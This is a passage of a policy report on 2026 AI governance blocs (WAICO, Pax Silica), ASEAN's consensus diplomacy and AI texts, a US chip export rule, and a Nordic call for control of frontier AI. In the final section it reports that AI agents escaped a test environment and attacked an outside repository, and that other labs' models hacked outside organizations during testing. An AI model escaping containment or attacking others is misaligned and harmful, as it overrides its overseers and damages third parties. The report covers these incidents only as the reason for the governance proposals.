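Although WAICO is based on a treaty, its published aims and functions include no limits on what members may build and no requirement to test models before release. A government can therefore have a legal duty to support WAICO without having to change much about its AI policy. WAICO may have more influence through technical standards. If member states buy systems that follow its standards, and Chinese companies help write those standards, Chinese products could become the easy choice even if no rule requires them. The Business Times similarly argues that the organization can shape how countries use AI without official authority.

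WAICO members held their first meeting in Beijing in November, before the organization was fully operating. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and called for affordable access to computing power and models. An Iranian official also accused the United States and Israel at the meeting of killing schoolchildren with the help of military AI. Members will have trouble pursuing that complaint in WAICO if it keeps to civilian uses, but the accusation shows that they bring their own disputes to the organization, not only China's.

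### Kazakhstan signed up to both

Kazakhstan is the only country named as both a member of Pax Silica and a signatory of the WAICO agreement. Its minister Zhaslan Madiyev signed for Pax Silica in Washington on 25 June 2026 and for WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, called WAICO's creation "a decision of historic significance", according to Akorda, the presidential website. Seven of the 24 Pax Silica signatories are missing from the lists above, so the overlap could be slightly larger.

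None of the ten governments that endorsed the San Francisco Declaration is a named signatory of the WAICO agreement. It is fairly easy for a government to belong to one group that promises investment and another that promises training, but it could be much harder to help Washington keep sensitive technology away from hostile actors while working in Shanghai to spread technology more widely. Kazakhstan has so far avoided that problem by not endorsing the San Francisco Declaration, the stricter American text.

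Governments hedged far more often when doing so carried fewer consequences. In 2024, for example, dozens sponsored both the US and the Chinese UN resolutions on AI. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Pax Silica has only 24 signatories and a UN resolution is open to every member state, but one confirmed member of both Pax Silica and WAICO is still a low number. In Southeast Asia, seven countries have signed the WAICO agreement, while Singapore and the Philippines are in Pax Silica. Singapore still dealt with both powers in the week of the San Francisco meeting.

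Beijing has tried to increase the overlap. It invited the European Commission to join WAICO after the EU had joined Pax Silica, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which cites the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, also invited the United States, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. These invitations carry little risk for China, because the Americans would either join an organization that China designed or look like the side that prefers blocs.

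### Exclusive circle or trusted partners?

Beijing complains that Washington is using security as an excuse to shut China out. In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused the ten governments of building an "exclusive small circle" and "blockading" the AI supply chain. It argued that because AI relies on shared open-source work, hardware made in many countries and a variety of markets, excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and lose American companies their customers. In Shanghai, Xi similarly opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

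China presents WAICO as the open alternative. Its foreign ministry has said the organization reflects the hopes of the Global South and will "bridge the AI divide", according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). Countries can join regardless of their political system or values. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

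Washington argues that relying on too few suppliers is dangerous. The ten governments say in the San Francisco Declaration that excessive dependence exposes countries to disruption and economic coercion, and that trusted partners can reduce this dependence by diversifying. They also object to "non-market policies and practices" that distort competition. The State Department adds that no country can secure these supply chains alone. Israel calls the approach "Collaborative Sovereignty", meaning that countries protect their technology together so that each relies less on outsiders.

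The declaration never names China, but the charge of exclusion is hard to dismiss because the aim in Helberg's remarks, a lead that no competitor can overcome, goes far beyond a reliable supply of minerals. However, China's share of rare-earth refining gives other countries a good reason to want new suppliers even if they don't want to contain China. A government such as India's or Singapore's can endorse the declaration for that reason without joining the rest of the American strategy.

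The two sides also disagree about what the danger is. The San Francisco signatories treat the unauthorized transfer of technology as a threat, while WAICO's supporters mostly object to restrictions on transfer. This dispute over supply and access has little to do with the risks frontier models themselves may create. Xi did call for AI to stay under human control, and the American group plans to work on the "security and resilience" of AI. In San Francisco, an Emirati official discussed the security of AI models with the president of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. Better protection against theft could make it harder for criminals to obtain a dangerous model. But a company could protect its model perfectly from theft and still release a model that behaves dangerously, and neither group has announced a way to prevent that.

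### Do material benefits hold members better?

Benefits should make a grouping more attractive. State C from the earlier example would have gained 5 from signing but stayed out because its expected costs were 6. Suppose the sponsor now promises C an investment worth 3. C's total benefit rises to 8, which exceeds its costs, so it joins. But if C thinks the money has only a one-in-three chance of arriving, the promise is worth 1. C's total benefit is then 6, the same as its costs, so it has no reason to sign.

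Even real money may not keep C in the grouping for long, because once the sponsor has paid for a port or trained a group of officials, C can leave and keep most of the benefit. A supply of chips that needs new export licences every year gives C more reason to stay, because the sponsor can stop the supply. Such benefits also make members dependent on the sponsor, so a grouping may hold together well because its members would lose too much by leaving.

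Both groupings have promised more than they have delivered so far.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Started | December 2025 | Agreement signed in July 2026 |
| Legal form | Non-binding declarations | Treaty, for states that complete their approval |
| Size | 24 signatories by September 2026 | 38 signatories by November 2026 |
| Main subject | Secure supplies of minerals, chips and energy | Access to AI, shared standards and training |
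| Benefits announced | Planned $250 million fund; economic zone in the Philippines | 5,000 places on courses and seminars |
| Practical work | Five proposed working groups | First meeting held; not yet fully operating |

Xi announced the 5,000 training places the day after the signing ceremony, according to InfoCom. He offered them to developing countries generally and said China would work with regional bodies such as ASEAN, the Arab League and the African Union. A government might therefore get its officials trained without joining WAICO, so the offer is good publicity but a weak reason to stay a member.

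The membership figures don't show that material benefits work better than principles. Pax Silica took nine months to grow from seven signatories to 24, while the New Delhi declaration had 88 endorsers on 21 February, though it offered little more than voluntary initiatives. A group that gives out money or scarce chips has a reason to stay small, since its members have to share them with each new member, whereas the host of a general declaration can add names without giving anything up.

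No member is known to have left either grouping, but this is weak evidence that they will last because so little time has passed. By early December 2026, Pax Silica was about a year old, the WAICO agreement less than five months and the San Francisco Declaration about three weeks. The Bletchley Declaration also looked sound at that age, and the United States turned away from the summit texts only after a change of government.

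Pax Silica hasn't been through such a change. It depends heavily on the State Department, much as the American declaration on military AI did. WAICO should be harder to abandon because it has a treaty, a headquarters and a host government that wants it to succeed. But a treaty can keep an organization in existence without making its members do much. Both will be better tested when one power asks a member to give up something valuable from the other, such as a Chinese data-centre contract or a supply of American chips.

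## ASEAN between the United States and China

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has eleven members, most of which have joined either WAICO or Pax Silica. It adopts declarations by consensus. Objections from one or two members have more than once blocked or weakened a text on the South China Sea, where China's claims overlap with those of several members. On AI, however, ASEAN has adopted a series of texts since 2024 with little visible trouble.

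### Consultation and consensus

Five countries founded ASEAN in 1967, and some of them had recently been close to war with one another. They made a habit of deciding by *musyawarah* and *mufakat*, the Indonesian and Malay words for consultation and consensus. Officials talk in private, often for months, and bring a proposal to a formal meeting only when they expect nobody to object. The ASEAN Charter, a treaty in force since 2008, made this a rule, stating that decision-making "shall be based on consultation and consensus".

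If ministers can't agree, the leaders may decide how to settle the matter, but the leaders also work by consensus. The Charter's one partial way around this is the "ASEAN Minus X" formula, which lets some members carry out an economic commitment before the others if all members agree to use it. The formula doesn't apply to political statements.

This makes a contested text fragile. As a hypothetical example, if each of the eleven members independently had a 5% chance of objecting, the text would pass about 57% of the time (0.95^11). If each had a 1% chance, it would pass about 90% of the time.

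The ASEAN chair changes every year. It has a good deal of influence because it sets the agenda, oversees the drafting and judges whether members have reached a consensus.

### What the 2002 declaration left open

In November 2002 China and the ten countries then in ASEAN signed the Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea. The Philippines and Vietnam had wanted a binding code, but China had not, and ASEAN's members disagreed about which waters a code should cover. The governments therefore settled for a political declaration that named no area. They promised restraint, including not settling people on "presently uninhabited" islands and reefs, and agreed to work towards a code later, again by consensus. They did not agree on guidelines for carrying out the declaration until 2011.

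From late 2013 China built artificial islands, some with military runways, on reefs it already held. China could argue that the clause on uninhabited features didn't cover them, though building a runway in disputed waters is hard to describe as restraint. *South China Sea code 70% 'agreed'* (2026), a Philippine press report, describes the declaration as having largely failed to prevent tensions at sea. No member has repudiated it, but, like the UN cyber norms, it has done little to restrain its strongest member.

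### Phnom Penh, July 2012

ASEAN's best-known failure came at a meeting that China did not attend. Philippine and Chinese ships had been in a stand-off at Scarborough Shoal since April 2012. When ASEAN's foreign ministers met in Phnom Penh that July, the Philippines wanted their communiqué to mention the shoal, and Vietnam wanted it to mention the offshore zones in which coastal states have rights to fish, oil and gas. Other ministers offered compromise wording, but Cambodia, which chaired the meeting, rejected it. As at Charlevoix, one dispute sank the whole document, and the meeting ended without a communiqué for the first time in ASEAN's 45 years.

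Most outside observers blamed Cambodia's dependence on China. China was a major lender to Cambodia, and in 2011 Cambodia approved about ten times as much investment from China as from the United States. President Hu Jintao visited Phnom Penh in spring 2012, just before Cambodia hosted an ASEAN summit. That September, Reuters reported that China had promised Cambodia more than $500 million in loans and grants and had thanked it for helping maintain good relations between China and ASEAN.

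Cambodia gave a different account. Its foreign minister, Hor Namhong, said the meeting was "not a court" that could rule on the dispute. His government saw the shoal as a matter between the Philippines and China, and believed that naming it would have put all ten members on one side. Cambodian officials denied taking orders from Beijing and blamed the Philippines and Vietnam for giving up the whole communiqué over one paragraph.

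This account has some merit, since the Philippines and Vietnam could also have yielded, and the consensus rule gave Cambodia as much right to refuse as any other member. But ASEAN had named a disputed feature before. In 1995, after China occupied Mischief Reef, ASEAN's foreign ministers called for an early resolution of the problems there, and nobody seems to have thought they were acting as a court. ASEAN was smaller then, however, and Cambodia did not join until 1999.

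The formula from the start of this report helps explain why Cambodia was a likely objector. Cambodia has no claim to the disputed islands, so *b*, its benefit from a statement about them, was close to zero. Even a slight risk to its Chinese loans would have outweighed that benefit, whether or not China asked it to object. The money is weaker evidence of Chinese influence than it looks, because China was paying for roads and dams in Cambodia long before 2012. China's thanks to Cambodia in September are stronger evidence.

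Indonesia's foreign minister, Marty Natalegawa, flew around the region to repair the damage, and within about a week Cambodia issued six agreed principles on ASEAN's behalf. They mention the 2002 declaration, restraint and international law, but not the shoal. So Cambodia would accept a common position on the South China Sea as long as it did not mention a particular incident.

In November 2012, Cambodia overreached as ASEAN's chair. Kao Kim Hourn, a Cambodian foreign ministry official, announced that ASEAN's leaders had agreed not to internationalize the South China Sea dispute. President Benigno Aquino of the Philippines objected in front of the other leaders that there had been no such consensus. Two months later the Philippines, which could get nothing from a declaration, began an arbitration case against China.

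### The statement that lasted a few hours

In June 2016, shortly before an international tribunal ruled on the South China Sea dispute, ASEAN's foreign ministers met their Chinese counterpart in Yunnan. Malaysia's foreign ministry released an ASEAN statement expressing "serious concerns" about events at sea, then withdrew it within hours, saying the text needed urgent amendments. No amended version followed, and several governments issued their own statements. Diplomats told reporters that China had put pressure on Laos, the chair that year, and on Cambodia. Indonesia said the document had only been guidance for ministers talking to the press.

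An arbitral tribunal ruled on 12 July 2016 that China's sweeping claims in the South China Sea had no basis in international law. China rejected the ruling, and less than two weeks later ASEAN's foreign ministers issued a communiqué that didn't mention it. Reuters reported that Cambodia had insisted on the omission. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, had just announced about $600 million in Chinese aid, but he had publicly opposed the arbitration for weeks, so China may have been rewarding a position he already held.

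ASEAN avoided another meeting that ended without an agreed text. By then its drafters had found a way to record a complaint that some members didn't share. They would "take note" of concerns expressed by "some ministers", though readers could usually guess which ones. This wording singles out the critics, whereas a footnoted reservation singles out the member that objects to the text.

### Four-fifths of a code

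The South China Sea code of conduct promised in 2002 is still unfinished. In 2023 ASEAN and China gave themselves three years to complete it, and the Philippines, chairing ASEAN in 2026, made finishing it a priority. Negotiators held nine rounds of talks that year. On 15 November the Philippine foreign secretary, Theresa Lazaro, announced that they had provisionally agreed on about 80% of the paragraphs, up from roughly half before the Philippines took the chair, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to inherit South China Sea code talks with key issues unresolved* (2026).

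The 80% figure is a poor guide to how close ASEAN and China are to agreement. The Straits Times' *ASEAN, China reach provisional agreement on 80% of South China Sea code* (2026) noted that one of Lazaro's officials had put it at 70% three days earlier, and that Lazaro had said 77% the day before. The figure counts paragraphs, so one about friendly cooperation has the same weight as one about where the code applies. Of the four main issues, governments had settled only how the code would relate to the 2002 declaration, which is to serve as its foundation. They still had to agree on whether the code would be legally binding and what area it would cover.

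China's objection to a binding code isn't the only obstacle. Lazaro said that some countries were sensitive about a binding text partly because their own parliaments might have to ratify it. Interaksyon's *ASEAN, China fail to conclude South China Sea code of conduct* (2026) quotes Collin Koh, a maritime security analyst in Singapore, as saying that "intramural divergences within ASEAN" also played a significant role, including over the code's geographical scope. Some members' claims overlap with one another's as well as with China's, so a clear map of where the code applies would disappoint at least one member even if China accepted it.

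CNA's *ASEAN, China reach provisional agreement on 80% of South China Sea code* (2026) reported that Lazaro thought another five or six months would be enough to finish the talks. That seems optimistic, since they have run for over two decades. Singapore will take over the talks when it chairs ASEAN in 2027.

Some ASEAN texts about the sea avoid this trouble. In May 2026, leaders adopted a Declaration on Maritime Cooperation and, in their summit statement, welcomed Cambodia's ratification of the UN law of the sea convention that February (ASEAN, 2026). Cambodia accepted maritime law in general and cooperation between coast guards. The texts that fail would put one government in the wrong or commit it to a boundary.

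### Guides that leave the law to each country

ASEAN's first major AI text was the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which digital ministers released in Singapore in February 2024. It contains principles such as transparency, fairness and accountability, and advises companies on how to assess risk and how much to involve humans in a system's decisions. Linklaters' *Association of Southeast Asian Nations provides guidance on AI governance and ethics* notes that the guide is voluntary and not legally binding. According to the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World, it covers "traditional" AI in commercial uses and leaves out military and dual-use systems. In 2025 ministers added a guide to generative AI and a roadmap for responsible AI.

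Each government decides how to apply the guides at home. They "cannot supersede local laws", as Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) puts it. The same deference recurs in most of what ASEAN has adopted since:

- In ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), ministers promote data flows across borders "while respecting domestic data protection and privacy legal frameworks".
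- The AI Safety Network will work on a "voluntary and non-binding basis, respecting national sovereignty", according to the summary in CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* (2025).
- The 2026 declaration on small firms encourages voluntary AI governance frameworks "in accordance with their respective national laws, regulations and policies", as Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth* reports it.

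These phrases make the texts easy to accept. Vietnam passed a binding AI law in December 2025, while several of its neighbours have little more than guidelines, and none of them has to change anything to accept the texts. Trajano (2025), in a brief for the National Bureau of Asian Research, defends the voluntary approach because members differ widely in infrastructure and readiness, but he thinks ASEAN should start considering binding rules. Modern Diplomacy also calls for regional regulation, partly because it would give members "collective leverage" that guidelines cannot.

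ASEAN also endorsed an AI statement with the United States in October 2024. Leaders promised to make AI safer in line with several existing texts, including President Biden's executive order on AI, and to cooperate through "voluntary knowledge sharing" and technology transfers (ASEAN, 2024). President Trump revoked the order three months later, so the statement lost one of the texts it relied on without anyone having to withdraw from it.

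### A safety network still to be launched

ASEAN leaders adopted the declaration on the ASEAN AI Safety Network in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). The network is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop safeguards. Malaysia, which held the chair that year, had made the network one of its priority economic projects (MyDIGITAL, *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network*, 2025).

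The ASEAN AI safety network has taken longer to set up than planned. In August 2025, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, looked forward to its formal establishment "by early 2026" (Malay Mail, 2025). In January 2026, digital ministers endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026). In July, however, Kao was still saying that the network "will be formally established within this year" (*Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, 2026). ASEAN doesn't seem to have announced a launch at its Manila summit in November.

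The declaration has passed the membership test but only partly passed the follow-up test. Its weak point is probably money. Leaders left ministers to work out how the network would operate and who would pay for it, and according to CADE's summary, Malaysia is to bring back a proposal. Malaysia no longer holds the chair, but it has a reason to persist because the secretariat will be in its capital.

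The network has kept the word "safety" in its name, while Britain and the United States have both dropped it from the names of their institutes. The Hanoi declaration, adopted a month before the New Delhi summit, also promises "collective safety efforts" and refers to AI's "opportunities and risks". The New Delhi text avoids both "safety" and "risks". The United States was a possible signatory in New Delhi but isn't a member of ASEAN, so Southeast Asian drafters didn't need its agreement. They may also have considered the words harmless because nothing in these texts limits what a company may release.

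### Help for small firms

On 15 November 2026, leaders adopted the ASEAN Leaders' Declaration on AI-Powered MSME (micro, small and medium enterprise) Growth. They want small businesses to get affordable AI tools, cloud services and training, and they encourage members to teach entrepreneurs to question AI systems' output. Asianet Newsable's account also mentions human oversight, cybersecurity and the protection of personal data.

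No government is likely to object to the text. The follow-up is stronger than the wording suggests, because the Philippines, which proposed the text, will keep coordinating with other members to report progress under an action plan. Governments will be able to use the report to compare progress, though a promise of "encouraging" small firms to use AI is hard to break.

Malaysia sponsored the safety network and the Philippines sponsored the small-firms declaration, each in the year it chaired ASEAN. A chair wants something to announce at its summit, so it has good reason to propose a text that all the other members can accept. The next chair has its own project to launch, which may be why ASEAN finds it easier to adopt AI texts than to carry them out.

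### Four days in November 2026

The small-firms declaration came at the start of an unusually crowded few days.

- On 15 November, as ASEAN's leaders met in Manila, Singapore endorsed the US-led San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains.
- On 16 November its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, welcomed China's proposal to make 2027 the Year of ASEAN-China AI Cooperation, as CNA's *Practical cooperation in digital domain, AI can unlock opportunities for ASEAN, China* reported. In Washington, the Commerce Department issued new controls on advanced chips going to Southeast Asia.
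- On 17 November Japan and ASEAN launched an AI Safety and Security Partnership. Trump arrived in Manila, and Singapore took over the chair's gavel from the Philippines.
- On 18 November the APEC summit opened in Shenzhen.

Singapore's two moves are more compatible than they look. The San Francisco text is about protecting technology, whereas Wong talked to the Chinese about using it and praised China as "a leader in AI applications". A country can guard its chips and still adopt a Chinese scheduling program for its ports. Wong had also prepared for a practical job, because Singapore will chair ASEAN throughout the year of cooperation.

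In the same speech, he went beyond what each side wanted to hear by asking for a South China Sea code that accords with international law, according to The Straits Times' *Strong bonds between China, ASEAN show way forward amid global uncertainty* (2026). Singapore is hedging by dividing subjects fairly clearly between the two powers, working with Washington on the security of supply and with Beijing on applications and trade. This division will be harder to maintain if either power decides that applications are also a security matter.

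China first suggested the AI year in July. By the end of the Manila meeting, Global Times' *China-ASEAN Summit yields progress on FTA, AI co-op* (2026) reported it as settled and cited existing projects such as a bilingual disease-detection system on the border with Vietnam and crop monitoring in Laos and Cambodia. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said China had also agreed to technology transfer and more training for Malaysia and other ASEAN members, according to the Arabic-language Elbalad News.

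Japan offers a third source of help. Its new partnership will look for ways to deal with emerging weaknesses and threats linked to AI, according to EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026), though Japan doesn't seem to have published a budget for it. The partnership builds on a January joint statement on developing AI in local languages, which began with a plan for a Khmer language model for Cambodia. At the January meeting, Japan's communications minister said many countries wanted "a foundation that avoids excessive reliance on foreign systems" (The Nation, *Japan backs ASEAN's needs-driven AI development initiative*). Japanese help is foreign too, but the region doesn't already depend on a Japanese frontier model. An ASEAN member that accepts Japanese help may also attract less suspicion from Beijing than one that accepts American help.

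Trump was less accommodating. In Manila he told leaders that the United States was ahead of everyone in "super intelligence" and would stay ahead, according to Head Topics' press round-up *ASEAN adopts online scam principles*. Two years earlier, his predecessor's joint statement with ASEAN had at least mentioned sharing technology.

### What the new chip rule does

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes two main parts of the rule of 16 November. The first requires a US licence for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because Washington sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The second requires a licence for the chips used by any data centre, wherever it is, that gives companies from China and certain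 other countries access to more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide.

Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* gives that date as 19 November, so the period would end on 17 February 2027. Washington also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions. China called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*.

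The table compares the four members named in the rule with the rest of ASEAN.

| Member | AI grouping | Named in the chip rule | Coastal waters that China also claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunei | WAICO | No | Yes |
| Cambodia | WAICO | No | No |
| Indonesia | WAICO | Yes | Yes |
| Laos | WAICO | No | No |
| Malaysia | WAICO | Yes | Yes |
| Myanmar | WAICO | No | No |
| Philippines | Pax Silica | No | Yes |
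| Singapore | Pax Silica | Yes | No |
| Thailand | None known | Yes | No |
| Timor-Leste | None known | No | No |
| Vietnam | WAICO | No | Yes |

Joining a grouping doesn't seem to have determined which countries were on the American list. Singapore endorsed Washington's declaration one day and appeared on the list the next, whereas Vietnam and Cambodia, which had joined the Chinese organization, did not appear. The most likely explanation is that the rule is based on where data centres are located. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, while the State Department is responsible for Pax Silica, so endorsing one part of the US government's initiative evidently counted for little with another part.

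The last column fits a simple theory of blocs just as poorly. Four of the five members whose waters China claims have joined WAICO, so they apparently treat Chinese AI standards as a separate issue from their maritime disputes with China.

### Reliance on both

International Business Times UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* reports that Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit (roughly $94 billion) of data-centre-related investment since 2021, and that Thailand had attracted about $22.6 billion by February 2026. Much of this investment depends on American chips. On 17 November, shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to the data-centre boom fell by nearly 20%. Singapore began talks with Washington about how the rule would work.

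The customers are often Chinese. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to a Business Standard report citing Nikkei Asia. Part of Southeast Asia's new industry therefore rents American hardware to Chinese companies, and a government that hosts this business can lose if either side withdraws.

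Reliance on China is broader. China's premier, Li Qiang, said in Manila that trade between China and ASEAN exceeded $1 trillion in 2025 and grew by another 29.6% in the first ten months of 2026, according to Daily Tribune's *China-ASEAN trade tops $1T as leaders push stronger ties* (2026). Total two-way investment has passed $500 billion. Interaksyon's *Chinese premier lauds 'extraordinary' ties with ASEAN ahead of Trump visit* (2026) puts the bloc's combined economic output at about $3.9 trillion, so trade with China equals roughly a quarter of it.

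There are few reliable figures on how much Southeast Asia uses Chinese models. In 2025 AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, built a version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen, after basing earlier versions on American models. That May, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the remarks within about a day. The Singaporean choice was probably less risky, because Qwen is open-weight and AI Singapore would keep its copy if relations with China deteriorated. A large order of Huawei chips would have annoyed the US government, which licenses exports of Nvidia's chips.

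The United States can put pressure on ASEAN members more quickly than China can, since it can delay a chip shipment within a month. China could do far more economic damage, but it would also hurt its own exporters. Neither country is known to have used such pressure over an ASEAN AI declaration.

### Why the AI texts pass

ASEAN may have succeeded on AI partly because its guides, network and small-firms declaration require so little. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 2012 paragraph on Scarborough Shoal would have required nothing of anyone, and disagreement over it still prevented ASEAN from issuing the communiqué.

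A demanding text does not always fail. On 14 November 2026 members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which sets common rules on electronic payments, digital identity and data flows, according to The Business Times' *PM Wong敦促尽快达成实质性的南中国海行为准则* (2026). Kao described it as legally binding and said it provides for cooperation on AI. Negotiations took a little over three years. Governments still have to ratify and apply the agreement, but they were willing to bind themselves by treaty on data while still arguing over whether a maritime code should be binding.

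| Text | Legal form | Who would obviously lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communiqué naming Scarborough Shoal, 2012 | Non-binding | China | Blocked |
| South China Sea code, 2002 to 2026 | Disputed | One claimant or another, depending on the area | Unfinished |
| Maritime cooperation declaration, 2026 | Non-binding | Nobody | Adopted |
| AI guide, safety network and small-firms declaration, 2024 to 2026 | Non-binding | Nobody | Adopted |
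| Digital Economy Framework Agreement, 2026 | Treaty | Perhaps some protected businesses | Signed |

The results follow the third column more closely than the second. One state can train its small firms to use AI without stopping another from doing the same, whereas only one state can own a given reef. When a text clearly disadvantages a great power, that power has a reason to seek support from an ASEAN member, and on most subjects it will find it among the eleven governments. Five cases, chosen partly because they are well known, don't prove this, but they do count against explanations based on legal form alone.

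Outside money helps too, but mainly after members have adopted a text. China opened an AI application centre for ASEAN countries in Nanning in 2025 (*China, ASEAN pledge to strengthen AI cooperation*, People's Daily Online, 2025), and Japan is paying for language models. When rival funders compete to support cooperation, a member gains by accepting both offers. In the maritime case, if Cambodia's critics are right, Chinese money rewarded a member for refusing to agree. Foreign funding therefore makes consensus easier or harder depending on what the funder wants from the text. The safety network may face the same pressure if one government ends up providing a large share of its budget.

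ASEAN has not yet had to write an AI text on a subject where Washington and Beijing want opposite things. An obvious candidate, created by the chip rule, is how data centres should check who rents their computing power. Malaysia has already decided to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If Singapore, as chair, proposed a common ASEAN standard that also required data centres to identify their Chinese customers, the United States would probably welcome it and China would not. Cambodia and Laos would gain little from the standard and could lose a good deal of Chinese investment. Cambodia was in much the same position in 2012.

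## The 2026 call for control of frontier AI without the United States or China

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the UN on 21 September 2026. The leaders who signed it want mandatory testing of frontier AI and want governments to consider an international body to oversee it. Singapore was the only ASEAN member to endorse the call, and neither the United States nor China has endorsed it.

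The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a repository for AI software, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked outside organizations during testing. A few days before the launch, Støre compared the AI industry with the arms industry. He argued in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three weapons companies had said they were losing control of their products.

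### What the leaders asked for

The leaders addressed separate requests to companies, governments and the UN's members.

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations.
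- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs special treatment, such as the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. Before the institution could call a meeting, someone would have to define that level, test the model against it and report the result. The leaders left all of this for later. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that they specified no thresholds and set up no UN agency or global testing regime. They also did not propose giving the institution the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

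The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, because a company can't make tests mandatory for its competitors. Governments would have to do that by law, and the leaders stopped short of asking them to.

Testing before release also wouldn't have prevented the incidents that led to the call, because those happened during tests. In October, about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, addressed this gap more directly. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they wanted developers to keep frontier models off external networks at first. They also proposed an international body to set containment standards for models with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of serious incidents.

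Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to that agency from its start in 1957, and its inspectors track nuclear material, which is much harder to copy than an AI model. An AI agency without the United States and China would have no right to inspect most of the models it was created to monitor.

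### Most endorsers depend on the United States

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) launched with 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, as Finland's president and prime minister both signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries a day later, and by 24 September there were 22 countries. The table groups the 20 launch countries by their security ties with the United States.

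| Security ties with the US | Endorsers | Position on chips and models |
|---|---|---|
| NATO members | Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Latvia, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Turkey | Mostly American chips and models; the Netherlands and Germany supply chip-making equipment; Canada and Germany have some model companies |
| Other treaty ally | Australia | Mostly American chips and models; founding member of Pax Silica |
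| Host American forces or ships | Bahrain, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Data centres that need American export licences |
| No American guarantee | Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa | Mixed; Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa have signed the WAICO agreement |

Of the 31 NATO members other than the United States, 11 (35%) endorsed the call, compared with about 10% of all UN members apart from the United States and China. If dependence on the United States kept governments from signing, we would expect few of its allies to endorse the call. The higher rate doesn't mean that dependence makes governments sign, since NATO members tend to be rich countries with officials who follow AI, and a Norwegian and a Finn looking for support would naturally contact them early.

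Estonia, Latvia and Moldova are the most interesting endorsers. All three signed the first military AI declaration but not the A Coruña text in February 2026, when support fell. Worry about Washington was a plausible explanation then, at least for Estonia and Latvia, which are NATO members. Seven months later, all three endorsed this call, although the United States had not endorsed it either. Perhaps they are more careful about military subjects, or perhaps the summer's incidents had raised *b*, the benefit of signing, enough to outweigh the risk.

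The United States doesn't seem to have punished anyone for joining the call. In November Jacob Helberg, the official who runs Pax Silica, expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the San Francisco Declaration the following week, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). All except Sweden were on the call's launch list. Washington evidently still wanted them as partners in protecting its supply chains.

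Links with China didn't prevent support either. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa endorsed the call about two months after joining Beijing's organization. Kazakhstan has now joined both the American and Chinese groupings and endorsed a call that neither power has endorsed.

### Who is missing

Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India were not on the launch list, nor were ten of ASEAN's eleven members. None seems to have explained its absence. Some may have had too little time, because Støre was still contacting other leaders less than a week before the launch, but the call has stayed open to new names since.

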